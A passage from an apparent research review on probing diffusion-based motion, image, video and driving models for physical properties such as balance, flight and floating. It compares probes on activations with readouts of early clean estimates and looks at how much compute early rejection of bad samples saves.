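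In a check on 1,801 motion-capture clips of 86 real people, the labels marked 0.09% of frames as floating. The 297 stretches of real flight had a median downward acceleration of 9.65 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.77. HumanML3D fits every person to one standard skeleton, which usually also stretches the path of a jump. After this step, the median for the same flights was 10.33 m/s².

### Floating

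When MDM's figures jump, they fall with nearly the right acceleration. On the hand-written jump prompts, the median acceleration was 9.54 to 9.75 m/s² for the 50-step model, depending on the seed, and 9.13 to 9.22 m/s² for the 1,000-step model. Acceleration varies much more across individual generated jumps than across real ones, with a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s² on the jump-heavy prompts.

The common failure is floating. Typically, the figure is in an ordinary walking pose, but for about half a second its whole body hovers several centimetres above a floor that it touches elsewhere in the clip. On HumanML3D's captions, floating stretches make up 3.8 to 4.7% of the 50-step model's frames and 8.6 to 9.7% of the 1,000-step model's. Over all prompts, 9.4% of the 50-step model's motions and 17.7% of the 1,000-step model's contain some floating.

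These percentages depend on the thresholds. When Ghorbani lowered the contact heights by a quarter, the rates on the captions rose to 6.4–7.6% and 13.1–13.8%. The 1,000-step model produced floating motion about twice as often under every setting he tried.

The original rule for "airborne" checked only the feet, and it made the 1,000-step model's jumps appear to fall far too slowly, with median accelerations of 3.75 and 7.55 m/s² in two seeds. Ghorbani inspected 195 supposed flights from the 50-step model in which the body barely fell. In 48 of them a wrist or knee was near the floor, in another 48 the feet were raised but almost still, and 5 came from motions that never touched the floor. The remaining 94 were true floating. The current rule excludes the cases with a wrist or knee near the floor, but it cannot recognise missing scenery. When the prompt is "walks on a balance beam", the model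 generates a person without a beam, so the program counts nearly every sample as floating.

### What linear probes read early in generation

A fifth of the way through denoising, the noisy input contains about a tenth as much signal as noise. Ghorbani trained linear probes on each layer at this point to predict the labels of the finished motion. The table compares results from the best layer with those from a linear probe on the noisy input, averaged over three seeds.

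| Property of the finished motion | 50-step MDM: layer | 50-step MDM: noisy input | 1,000-step MDM: layer | 1,000-step MDM: noisy input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance (R²) | 0.838 | 0.383 | 0.697 | 0.175 |
| Static balance (R²) | 0.759 | 0.241 | 0.560 | 0.181 |
| Height of the lowest foot (R²) | 0.868 | 0.396 | 0.804 | 0.303 |
| In flight (AUC) | 0.973 | 0.801 | 0.926 | 0.759 |
| Fall rate, floating included (R²) | 0.820 | 0.209 | 0.692 | 0.193 |

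These properties are clearly easier to read from the layers than from the noisy input. But Ghorbani reports no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from what MDM learned and how much from mixing frames and text. The model also uses these layers to produce its own clean estimate, and comparing the layers with that estimate changes what we can conclude from these scores about hidden knowledge.

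Part of each score may come from recognising what the prompt asks for, even when whole prompts are held out for testing. A probe that detects "jumps forward" in the activations can predict that many frames will be in flight. Ghorbani therefore subtracted each prompt's average from both the labels and the predictions and correlated the remainders. A probe that only recognised prompts would have a correlation of zero. On the 50-step model the correlation was 0.85 for dynamic balance and 0.66 for flight, so the activations also carry information about the particular motion being generated. The flight probe relies more on the prompt than its AUC of 0.973 suggests.

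The last row of the table needs a similar correction. In the main data, floating stretches account for 76% of the frames with a fall rate on the 50-step model and 83% on the 1,000-step model. A probe can therefore score well by telling floating from falling, without predicting how fast anything falls. Ghorbani tested the two separately on the jump-heavy prompts, with all seeds pooled. A linear probe on the 50-step model told floating from falling with an AUC of 0.971, but its R² for the speed of falling bodies was only 0.374. On the 1,000-step model, that R² was 0.273. Label noise explains little of the low R², because the spread among real jumps would still allow an R² of 0.81 to 0.91.

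These scores show that a linear probe can predict much of what the figure will do long before the motion is finished. They don't show that MDM represents physics correctly, because the labels describe the generated figure, including its errors. Correctly predicting that the figure will float counts as much as correctly predicting a proper jump.

With the seeds pooled, a linear probe for dynamic balance reached a lower R² on MotionDiffuse (0.620) than on the two versions of MDM (0.850 and 0.720). The AUC for flight on MotionDiffuse was 0.951. The gap in balance may reflect the noise schedule more than the network, because a fifth of the way through denoising, MotionDiffuse's input has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.002, about a fiftieth of MDM's.

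Both designs work directly on body poses. MotionGPT and related models instead first turn motion into discrete codes, which a transformer then processes much as a language model processes words. Ghorbani tested no models of this kind and warns that they may behave differently. Researchers could still compute the same labels, but only after a decoder has turned the codes back into poses, and one code usually covers several frames.

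### Separating pose from identity

Balance and flight are defined the same way for every body. Animation software needs a stronger separation between a person's pose and identity, because it has to copy only the pose. *Compact Motion Embeddings for Feed-Forward Unified Human Animation* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes a picture of one person adopt the pose of another. A frozen image encoder, DINOv3, processes the frame that shows the pose, and a small transformer compresses the result into two vectors, called the motion embedding. Despite its name, the embedding describes the pose in a single frame.

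They tested what the embedding contains by retrieval, without a trained probe. For each query image, they found the gallery image with the nearest embedding and compared the two. When the gallery showed other people, the match's body joints were on average 78.1 pixels from the query's, compared with 84.9 for DINOv3's own summary vector and 110.8 for random matches. For head pose, the embedding and DINOv3 were nearly equal. The large difference was in identity. When the gallery included other pictures of the same person, the nearest match showed that person in 0.1% of queries, compared with 9.5% for DINOv3.

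Park and colleagues trained the embedding to discard identity. One term in the training loss pulls it towards the embedding of a drawing of the same pose and away from the embedding of the same person in another pose. Without this term, the output took on the hair and face shape of the person whose pose it copied, and its facial similarity to the intended person fell from 0.70 to 0.06.

Retrieval is also a weaker test than probing of whether an embedding has lost information about identity. The nearest match depends on whatever varies most in the embedding, so identity could still be encoded in a direction that contributes little to the distance. Similarly, a speaker's identity can take up a small share of a speech model's activations and still be easy to decode. A linear probe trained to identify the person would test whether the motion embedding still encodes identity.

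### Appearance, movement and posture

People can also be recognised by how they move, and Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, examined whether video models use this. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws, so that every player performed the same action. Each clip came in three versions, showing the player's full appearance, a silhouette or a skeleton. They retrained all the video models' weights for each kind of input, so the experiment compares what a model can learn from each input. Despite the paper's title, it does not probe the activations of a frozen model.

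In one test the players wore jerseys that also appeared in training, and in the other they wore different ones. The table gives the percentage of clips for which the model named the right player. Guessing would give 0.8%.

| Model | Input | Familiar jerseys | New jerseys |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | Full appearance | 98.6 | 5.3 |
| MViTv2 | Silhouette | 98.4 | 89.1 |
| MViTv2 | Skeleton | 97.8 | 94.0 |
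| VideoMAEV2 | Full appearance | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Silhouette | 95.5 | 84.4 |
| UniFormerV2 | Full appearance | 97.5 | 22.9 |
| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.7 | 88.8 |

Models trained on the full-appearance clips learned to rely mostly on clothing, even though those clips show the same movements as the silhouettes. This is clear evidence of a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the silhouette models recognise movement. Resizing the clips removed information about absolute height, but silhouettes and skeletons both preserve body proportions. Blurring the outlines barely lowered accuracy, from 98.4% to 97.0% for MViTv2 with familiar jerseys, but blurred outlines still show proportions such as arm length.

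Posture explains much of the rest, so what Lei and colleagues call a motion signature is partly a characteristic way of standing. An image model given only the first frame of each silhouette clip identified the player 77% of the time, and 90% when given several frames as separate images. The video models, given the same frames in order, reached 95 to 98%.

Posture is even more informative for identifying what someone is doing. Farahmandi and Blohm (2026), in *Classifying Daily Activities Needs Posture, Reconstructing Them Needs Motion*, extracted joint paths from videos of 77 people performing 16 everyday activities, including walking and crawling. They compared three ways to summarise each path as a short list of numbers, and identified the activity with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Two of the summaries use fixed formulas or fitted curves and the third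 comes from a small neural network, so the study is mostly about features of the input.

The simplest summary, the average position of each of 16 joints (48 numbers per clip), worked as well as any, with 96% accuracy. When Farahmandi and Blohm added terms for how the positions change over time, the classifier did no better on new clips. A summary that combines five smooth curves per coordinate also reached 96%, and the neural network's 32 numbers gave 89%.

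The result reversed when the task was to rebuild the movement. The five curves produced natural motion, while the average positions produced a frozen figure because an average position contains no change. The classification result matters more for probing, since it shows that people's activities can be classified almost perfectly from average positions, without any information about movement. A probe that identifies the activity from a motion model's activations may therefore be relying on posture alone. The average pose would be a suitable baseline, and a useful test would be to distinguish activities that pass through the same poses in opposite order, such as sitting down and standing up.

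### Motion attributes in human and robot video

A robot arm and a human arm can perform the same movement while looking different. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model represents movement similarly for both. Their model predicts upcoming video frames together with the actions of the person or robot in them. They propose extra training in which the model sees one person perform a task and predicts the frames and actions of another demonstration of that task, often recorded elsewhere. This training used only human demonstrations.

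Park and colleagues fitted regressors to the model's frozen activations, at the input positions reserved for actions, to predict nine quantities that describe the coming motion. They fitted each regressor on two embodiments (kinds of body or recording source) and tested it on a third. They scored the predictions with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they put all examples in the right order and about 0 if they are unrelated to the true values. The average was 0.18 on human video and 0.24 on robot video, compared with 0.06 and 0.01 for the original video model.

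Motion attributes are thus about equally readable from human and robot video, but only weakly in both cases. The original model's low scores are also a weak baseline, because it had never been trained to predict actions and nothing in its training would have led it to store useful information at those positions. Another comparison gives stronger support for a shared representation. Park and colleagues trained a second model in the same way on pairs of robot videos, fitted a mapping between the two models' activations on half of the clips, and used it to match the other half. The human-trained model's activations identified the right clip 76% of the time for human video and 60% for robot video, compared with 21% and 19% for the original model's activations.

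## Does a motion generator know more physics than its output shows?

A fifth of the way through denoising, MDM's clean estimate is already a complete motion, so Ghorbani could compute dynamic balance directly from it and compare the result with linear probes on the layers. On the 50-step model, the computed values reached an R² of 0.783 after a linear rescaling, compared with 0.838 for the probe on the best layer and 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate's 263 numbers per frame. The layer probe also scored highest for flight, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.935 for the linear probe on the estimate and 0.876 for the computed label.

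These results seem to show that the model has information about the motion that it leaves out of its output. Researchers have drawn similar conclusions about video generators. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, describe video diffusion models that "know more than they show". Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, conclude that physical information "is constructed inside the transformer during denoising". Applied to a model's output, the argument runs as follows:

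1. A probe on a layer predicts some property of the finished sample.
2. A readout of the model's output at the same step predicts it less accurately.
3. The more accurate readout must have had more information to work with.
4. The layer therefore contains information that the output lacks.

Ghorbani set out to confirm the conclusion for motion models. His measurements support the first two premises for dynamic balance and flight, but the third premise is false because a readout's score also depends on how well the readout can use its input.

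### Why a better probe score is not enough

MDM computes its clean estimate from the same activations that the probe reads. A fixed linear map turns the last layer's output into the estimate for the run with the text, and each earlier layer determines the next. Guidance then mixes in a second estimate, which depends only on the noisy input and the step number. Anyone who had all the activations of one layer, together with the noisy input, could therefore reconstruct the clean estimate exactly. The data-processing inequality then gives

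I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; a, xₜ) ≤ I(y; xₜ, u),

where y is a label of the finished motion, x̂₀ the clean estimate, a the activations of one layer, xₜ the noisy input and u the text. The estimate can't contain information about the outcome that the activations and the noisy input lack. In this sense every diffusion model "knows" at least as much as it shows, so the claim says nothing about a particular model.

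The inequality also means that any information about balance in the estimate was already in the layer, perhaps in an easier form. A weighted sum of joint positions and velocities can't express balance, because the support region changes shape depending on which joints touch the floor. If the layer already holds a number close to the balance value, a linear probe will predict balance better from the layer than from the estimate, even when the estimate determines that value exactly.

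Computing the balance from the estimate avoids this problem, but the formula treats an early estimate as if it were the finished motion, while a trained readout can learn how the two usually differ. The computed label for flight is also only a yes or no, so it can't rank uncertain frames, which lowers its AUC.

The last layer could still contain information that the clean estimate lacks. MDM's output map turns 512 numbers per frame into 263, so at least 249 independent directions in the layer have no effect on the estimate from that run. Ghorbani tested whether these directions hold additional information by using conditional probing with the clean estimate as the baseline.

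### The fair comparison

Ghorbani pooled the three seeds of each model and trained readouts on three inputs. The first was everything the estimate shows, meaning its 263 features plus the balance, foot contacts and other labels that the program computes from them. The second was the layer's 512 activations, and the third was both together. For each input he tried ridge regression with a range of penalties and five versions of a small neural network with a linear part. He kept the readout with the lowest error on a validation set of prompts and scored it on prompts not used in training or selection.

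Adding 512 inputs can lower a readout's score just by making overfitting easier. The readout given both the layer and the estimate could therefore use the estimate alone if that did better in validation.

A readout can also benefit from recognising the prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average does not fully remove this benefit. For example, when a prompt asks for a jump, the figure may tend to leave the ground near the middle of the clip. Each prompt had 12 motions per model, so Ghorbani also subtracted the average of those 12 at each frame. If a prediction has the form f(X) + h(c), where X is the readout's input and h depends only on the prompt and frame c, this subtraction cancels h, so neither the prompt nor the timing can raise the score on its own.

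The table shows results from one fifth of the way through denoising. Scores are R² for balance and fall rate, and AUC for flight and floating. The last four rows come from the jump-heavy prompts.

| Property and model | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain from the layer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic balance, 50-step MDM | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 (−0.001 to 0.001) |
| Dynamic balance, 1,000-step MDM | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 (−0.005 to 0.000) |
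| Dynamic balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0 (layer never chosen) |
| Flight, 50-step MDM | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 (−0.008 to 0.000) |
| Flight, 1,000-step MDM | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.002) |
| Flight, MotionDiffuse | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.939 | −0.004 (−0.009 to −0.001) |
| Floating or falling, 50-step MDM | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.000 (−0.009 to 0.008) |
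| Fall rate, 50-step MDM | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 (0.051 to 0.107) |
| Fall rate, 1,000-step MDM | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | 0.076 (0.053 to 0.096) |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | 0.025 (0.003 to 0.047) |

For dynamic balance on the 50-step model, the estimate now scores higher than the layer (0.889 versus 0.863), and adding the layer to the estimate doesn't improve the score. Across all eight layers, the largest gain from adding a layer was 0.007 for balance or flight on either version of MDM.

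Most of the reversal comes from extracting more information from the estimate. With the seeds pooled, a linear probe on the estimate's raw features reaches 0.767, the neural network reaches 0.869, and adding the computed labels raises this to 0.889. Tuning helps the layer much less, raising its score from 0.850 with a linear probe to 0.863. The estimate still roughly ties with the layer without the computed labels, which could be seen as an unfair advantage.

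The usual comparison can be misleading for MotionDiffuse. Balance computed from its very rough early estimates has an R² of 0.124, while a linear probe on a layer reaches 0.620. That gap is not strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because a tuned readout of the same rough estimates reaches 0.823.

Whether the layer adds anything depends on the readouts. When Ghorbani allowed only linear readouts, the layer added up to 0.02 on MDM and 0.05 to 0.07 on MotionDiffuse. The result for floating was also less clear in the main data, where few prompts produce airborne figures and the layer added 0.008 in AUC on the 50-step model and 0.026 on MotionDiffuse. These gains disappeared on the jump-heavy prompts, which supply more examples of airborne figures.

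### Planting a signal to test the method

Finding no gain is informative only if the method would have detected one. Ghorbani tested this on the 50-step model with a positive control. He took the part of the label that the estimate's readout had failed to predict, added noise to it, and planted the result in the layer's activations along a random direction. He adjusted the noise so that the best linear use of the planted signal would raise R² by 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02, and repeated the whole comparison.

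For dynamic balance, the method detected even the weakest signal, with a measured gain of 0.013 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.017), and the tuned readouts extracted more than the linear amount. The real layer's gain of 0.000 is therefore good evidence that it adds almost nothing these readouts could use.

For flight, the ordinary AUC did not detect the planted signal at any strength. It was already close to its maximum, and Ghorbani had selected the readouts by squared error rather than by AUC. The score within prompt and frame was more sensitive. It rose by 0.018 with the weakest planted signal and by 0.072 with the strongest, but changed by −0.008 with the real layer. Using that score, the method detected only floating signals of 0.01 or more, so a smaller gain could have gone unnoticed.

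The planted signal lies along a single direction, which is about the easiest form for a readout to find. The control doesn't show that the method would detect information spread across the activations in a more complicated way.

### The exception is how fast a jump falls

On the jump-heavy prompts, adding a layer to the estimate raised R² for the fall rate from 0.351 to 0.428 on the 50-step model. Converted into conditional usable information with the earlier formula, but in natural logarithms, this gain is

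½ ln[(1 − 0.351) / (1 − 0.428)] = ½ ln(0.649 / 0.572) = ½ ln(1.135) = 0.063 nats.

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the layer adds 0.09 bits. Fall rates among the generated jumps have a standard deviation of 2.24 m/s², and the added information reduces the typical prediction error from about 1.8 to 1.7 m/s². The gain is real but small, and most of the variation in fall rate remains unpredictable at this stage.

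Ghorbani tested whether the layer helps only by revealing when in the clip a jump happens. In 92% of the falling frames the estimate is airborne too, and the layer still adds 0.069 in those frames. A readout that processes all 30 recorded frames together could have recovered the timing from the estimate, but it also did better on the layer (R² of 0.379 versus 0.297). Giving the readout the encoded prompt made no difference.

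The usual comparison makes even this gain look almost three times as large as it is. A linear probe on the layer reaches 0.374, while the fall rate computed from the estimate reaches 0.152.

The evidence is weaker on the other models. On the 1,000-step MDM, the overall gain is almost the same, at 0.076, but it shrinks to 0.021 within prompt and frame. The gain was also only about 0.02 when Ghorbani trained on 50 or 100 prompts instead of 192. On MotionDiffuse, the gain is 0.025, and within prompt and frame its interval includes zero. When Ghorbani refitted the readouts twice with different validation prompts and starting weights, the gain was 0.022 the first time and exactly 0 the second, because the second refit never selected the layer.

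The gain also fades as generation proceeds. On both versions of MDM, the same layer adds 0.043 at 40% of denoising. By 60% no layer adds more than 0.02, and at 80% the interval for that layer includes zero. The gain has to disappear by the end, when the estimate becomes the finished motion. Ghorbani therefore measured a delay. For roughly the first two fifths of denoising, his readouts could extract some information about the fall rate from MDM's layers that they could not yet extract from the estimate.

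MotionDiffuse's noisier schedule does not fully explain its smaller gain. At 60% of denoising, its input has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.24, which falls between MDM's ratios at 20% and 40%. MotionDiffuse's gain there is 0.007, compared with 0.077 and 0.043 for MDM at those two points.

Ghorbani does not know which computation carries the extra information. In MDM, guidance could contribute, because mixing in the run without the text may obscure details that can be read from the layer.

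### How a small training set reversed the result

Ghorbani's pilot study used 64 prompts, 52 for training and 12 for testing. The balance computed from the estimate scored higher than the best layer, 0.832 to 0.814. In the main study, which used 250 prompts, the best layer scored higher.

The amount of training data explains the difference. The computed balance only has to be rescaled, so its R² stays at about 0.78 regardless of the number of prompts. A linear probe on the layer must learn 512 weights, and its R² rose from 0.553 with 13 training prompts to 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with all 200. The probe overtakes the computed balance between 52 and 100 prompts, and the pilot had slightly too few. The pilot's test set was also too small. When Ghorbani applied the same split to the larger data, even which of the two scored higher changed with the random seed.

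Like the tuned comparison, the pilot therefore showed no sign of hidden knowledge, but for an unrelated reason. If Ghorbani had stopped after the usual comparison in the larger study, he would have reported that the model encodes information about balance that its output doesn't show.

The tuned readouts also depend on the amount of training data. For dynamic balance on the 50-step model, the estimate's lead over the layer shrinks from 0.060 with 100 training prompts to 0.026 with 200, and much more data might eliminate it. The gain from adding the layer stays between −0.003 and 0.003 at every training-set size. For the fall rate, the layer's lead over the estimate levels off at about 0.075 from 100 prompts onwards.

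### Stopping bad samples early

If a model's activations revealed that a motion was going to fail, the software could stop and start again. Ghorbani simulated this with floating.

One simple rule, which needs no probe, is to stop a sample if the clean estimate at 20% of denoising already contains floating. On the 50-step model, 80% of the samples this rule stops would have floated, and it stops 59% of all samples that would have. The figures for the 1,000-step model are 82% and 47%.

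The savings are small because the alternative takes little extra compute. The software can complete each sample, check it for floating with almost no computation, and generate another only if the first one floats. With at most two attempts, this lowers the 50-step model's failure rate from 9.4% to 5.5% and takes 1.09 times as much compute as generating once. At the same failure rate, the early rule saves 3.4% of that compute and a linear probe on a layer saves 3.6%. The rule saves more for stricter targets and the 1,000-step model, up to 9.9%. The layer probe does about as well overall, and neither method is consistently better.

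Even a perfect detector would save little. With two attempts, the average cost per motion is 1 + 0.094 = 1.094 full samples. A perfect detector would stop every failing first attempt after 11 of its 50 steps and avoid the other 78% of the work. The saving is

0.78 × 0.094 / 1.094 = 0.067,

or 6.7%. More attempts raise the limit, but only to 14.9% with five attempts on the 50-step model and 22.5% on the other. Some prompts fail almost every time, such as walking on a balance beam, so restarting them rarely helps.

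### Five checks, and the limits of the study

Ghorbani recommends five checks before anyone concludes that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the clean estimate at the same step with the same kinds of readout as the activations, tuned in the same way. Report what each layer adds to it, and plant a signal to show how small a gain the test can detect.
2. Score predictions within groups that share a prompt or scene, and within frames where the timing is also shared. Repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data.
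3. Before concluding that an input lacks a property, try simple fixed transformations of it as well as linear probes.
4. Find out what makes the label vary. A score for "gravity" may mostly measure whether figures float.
5. If the purpose is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a score of the decoded preview, and report how much a perfect detector would save.

The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. He did not preregister the analysis, and he added the tuned readouts, the jump-heavy prompts and MotionDiffuse after seeing the first results. He also reports many confidence intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the weaker gains deserve caution. Both model designs were trained on the same motion capture dataset.

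The finding of no gain for balance and flight applies only to the readouts tested. A stronger readout might find a gain, because the data-processing inequality allows the layer to contain more information than the estimate. The study also includes no interventions, so it does not test whether MDM uses any of the information that the probes read, or whether changing the activations would change how fast a figure falls.

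### Early probes in image generators

Decoding an image generator's clean estimate gives a blurry preview of the picture. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) compared such previews with probes on the activations. Their probes are small neural networks that predict, a fifth of the way through generation, how an automatic evaluator will score the finished picture. For BLIP-ITM, which scores how well a picture matches its caption, the predicted and final scores had a rank correlation of 0.98. Running BLIP-ITM directly on the decoded preview gave a correlation of only about 0.52.

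This comparison resembles the one between a trained probe and a computed label in MDM. Guo and colleagues trained each probe on about 450,000 generated images, while BLIP-ITM had been trained on finished images and was not adapted to blurry ones. The result shows that BLIP-ITM performs poorly on previews, but the previews may still contain the information.

Captions may account for part of the high correlation, since some are harder to illustrate than others. The probe's training includes a term that ties its internal representation to the caption. Without that term, the correlation with ImageReward, another evaluator, fell from 0.99 to 0.66 on the generator FLUX.1-dev. But the probes can also distinguish between pictures made from the same caption. On Stable Diffusion 2, using a probe to choose the most promising of five unfinished pictures for each caption raised the average ImageReward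 score from 0.49 to 1.59.

*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking specific questions about the preview can recover more information from it. The method turns a prompt such as "a photo of four bananas" into questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where they are, and has an existing multimodal model answer them from the preview. The main test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and pairs of candidates, only one of which would turn out correct. From previews at step 8 of 40, Keystone identified the right candidate in 86% of pairs when the prompt specified a number of objects, while ImageReward did so in 52%, about the same as guessing. For prompts about position, the figures were 87% and 57%. Keystone's scores on the blurry previews were also higher than ImageReward's on the finished pictures, which were 72% for number and 66% for position.

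Keystone did much worse on colours, at 62%, so either the previews lack some of that information or its questions fail to extract it. Fan and colleagues show that early previews already reveal much of the outcome, but they did not compare the previews with activations, which could contain more. Video previews are informative too. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) compares quality scores for decoded previews with those for the finished videos, and finds that the difference levels off within about the first ten steps.

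A probe can save compute even if it reveals nothing hidden. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts picture quality from early attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt is linked to each part of the image. Its predictions have a correlation above 0.7 with the final scores. An earlier method, which decoded the preview and had a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model judge it, takes far more compute.

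Guo and colleagues report saving about 64% of the compute and Ghorbani less than a tenth, but they use different baselines. Guo and colleagues compare their method with finishing all five pictures for a caption. Running all five for a fifth of the steps and completing only one takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/5 = 0.36 of that compute. Ghorbani's baseline stops as soon as one motion passes, which usually happens on the first attempt. Early selection therefore saves the most when a user would otherwise generate many complete candidates and keep one.

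### Early probes in driving planners

In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe against a harder baseline. A diffusion driving planner starts from noise and produces a path for the car, and different noise gives different paths for the same scene. Zhang and colleagues generated 16 candidates per scene with each of three planners. The probe used activations from the first denoising step to pick which candidate to complete. The baseline selector decoded each first-step preview and chose the one with the best true score, using information that no planner has while driving.

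For the planner Alpamayo, the score is the average distance in metres between the completed path and the human driver's path, so lower is better. For ReCogDrive and HDP, the driving score is out of 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Choice of candidate | Alpamayo, one camera | Alpamayo, four cameras | ReCogDrive | HDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.758 m | 1.983 m | 86.07 | 88.61 |
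| Best true score of the preview | 3.409 m | 1.452 m | 86.15 | 88.75 |
| Linear probe on the first step | 3.089 m | 1.717 m | 87.11 | 89.11 |
| Best completed path | 1.670 m | 0.684 m | 90.09 | 90.87 |

The probe wins in three of the four settings. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with an unsuitable evaluator, but it doesn't show that the activations contain information the preview lacks. The true score measures how good the preview is, while the probe learned to predict how good the completed path will be. A readout trained on the previews could also learn how they tend to change, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one. They did train readouts on the completed paths, and the type of readout mattered. On Alpamayo with one camera, a linear readout of the path's coordinates chose worse than chance, at 4.066 m, while a neural network given the same coordinates reached 3.224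 m.

A motion's balance depends only on the motion, but the quality of a driving path also depends on the road and the traffic around it. The activations combine the path with the camera images, whereas the preview's coordinates contain only the path, so a fair baseline would use both the preview and the scene.

Using the probe to select candidates cuts Alpamayo's denoising evaluations from 160 to 25. Total running time falls by only 44% with one camera and 51% with four, because processing the images takes the same time either way. In simulated driving with eight candidates per decision, the probe improved Alpamayo's overall score and route progress compared with random selection. However, the collision rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 13.7% with one camera and from 4.0% to 4.7% with four.

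## Do video models represent physical laws, and where does the information come from?

A probe may be able to read a falling ball's speed from a video model's activations even if the model doesn't represent a law of gravity. Speed, direction and momentum describe the state of a scene, while a physical law relates its states at different moments. Most probing studies of video models test for states or, simpler still, for whether the event in a clip is physically possible.

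IntPhys is a common test of whether models can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. It uses computer-rendered clips and a design borrowed from cognitive science. In each impossible clip, an object vanishes or appears behind a screen (violating object permanence), changes shape while out of view (shape constancy), or turns up where its path could not have taken it (spatio-temporal continuity). The development set has 90 scenarios, each with two possible and two impossible versions, for a total of 360 clips.

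### Speed and direction in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed two families of video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both learn from clips with parts hidden. V-JEPA 2 predicts its own representation of the hidden parts, while VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels.

Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible IntPhys clips from impossible ones with around 50% accuracy, close to chance. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show one reliably.

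To find out which aspects of motion become readable at this depth, Joseph and colleagues rendered clips of a single ball moving in a straight line, either at constant velocity or accelerating. Linear probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. Probes that detect shuffled frames improved at a similar depth, but probes that count objects did not, so the jump isn't simply a general effect of depth.

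Direction may become readable later because it depends on the order of events. If a ball moves from one patch to its neighbour, both patches change by the same amount whichever way it moves. The size of local changes can therefore indicate speed, but finding the direction requires knowing which patch the ball left and which it entered.

Joseph and colleagues also looked for the computation behind the jump. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. About a third of the way through the model, some heads begin to attend to patches that are unusually close together in space and time. The researchers suppressed this local attention only in those layers and measured the effect on three tasks. The third task, classifying ImageNet photographs, involves no motion.

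| Suppressed attention | Direction (R²) | IntPhys (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Nearby in both, smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Local attention clearly matters for both video tasks and hardly at all for photographs, but the two video tasks seem to depend on it in different ways. Suppressing attention between nearby moments reduces the IntPhys score almost to chance but leaves direction fairly easy to decode, while the combined suppression has the opposite effect. The experiment measures only what can be decoded afterwards, so it does not show that the encoder uses direction when it predicts the hidden parts of a clip.

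### The argument against a physics engine

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people judge physical events. In one account, the mind works like the physics engine of a video game. It keeps a small set of variables, such as position and velocity, and reuses them for every prediction. In the other, people rely on separate rules and shortcuts for different situations. Joseph and colleagues conclude that video encoders are closer to the second account, for five reasons:

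- An engine would derive acceleration from velocity, but acceleration is readable just as early.
- It would store velocity as horizontal and vertical components. The encoders' layers separate speed from direction instead.
- It would store each variable in a few dimensions. When Joseph and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions that linear probes had found, new probes could still read the ball's direction of motion until they had removed 40 to 50 of them. Changing the encoded direction of motion also required pushing activations along dozens of dimensions at once.
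- It would keep an object's variables in one place, but after the jump, direction is readable from patches across the picture.
- It would use direction to judge whether an event is possible. The dimensions that probes use for these two tasks are nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 69°, and overlap no more than random ones would.

These results make the simplest kind of physics engine unlikely, but the last one is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that objects move left and right equally often in possible and impossible clips. Direction alone then doesn't predict whether a clip is possible, so using it wouldn't help a linear probe for possibility. The encoder could still compute possibility from direction, for example by checking for a sudden reversal, and store the answer in a new dimension. In the exclusive-or example, the layer computed y from a and b although y was uncorrelated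 with either. Also, a variable that started out compact would survive repeated removal if the encoder had copied it into many dimensions in slightly different forms.

### The choice of probe changes the ranking

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares five encoders and one generator, LTX-Video, using three kinds of probe. Two of them, a linear probe and a small neural network, receive the average of all tokens. The third, a temporal attentive probe, is a small transformer that receives the tokens separately, so it can compare different moments.

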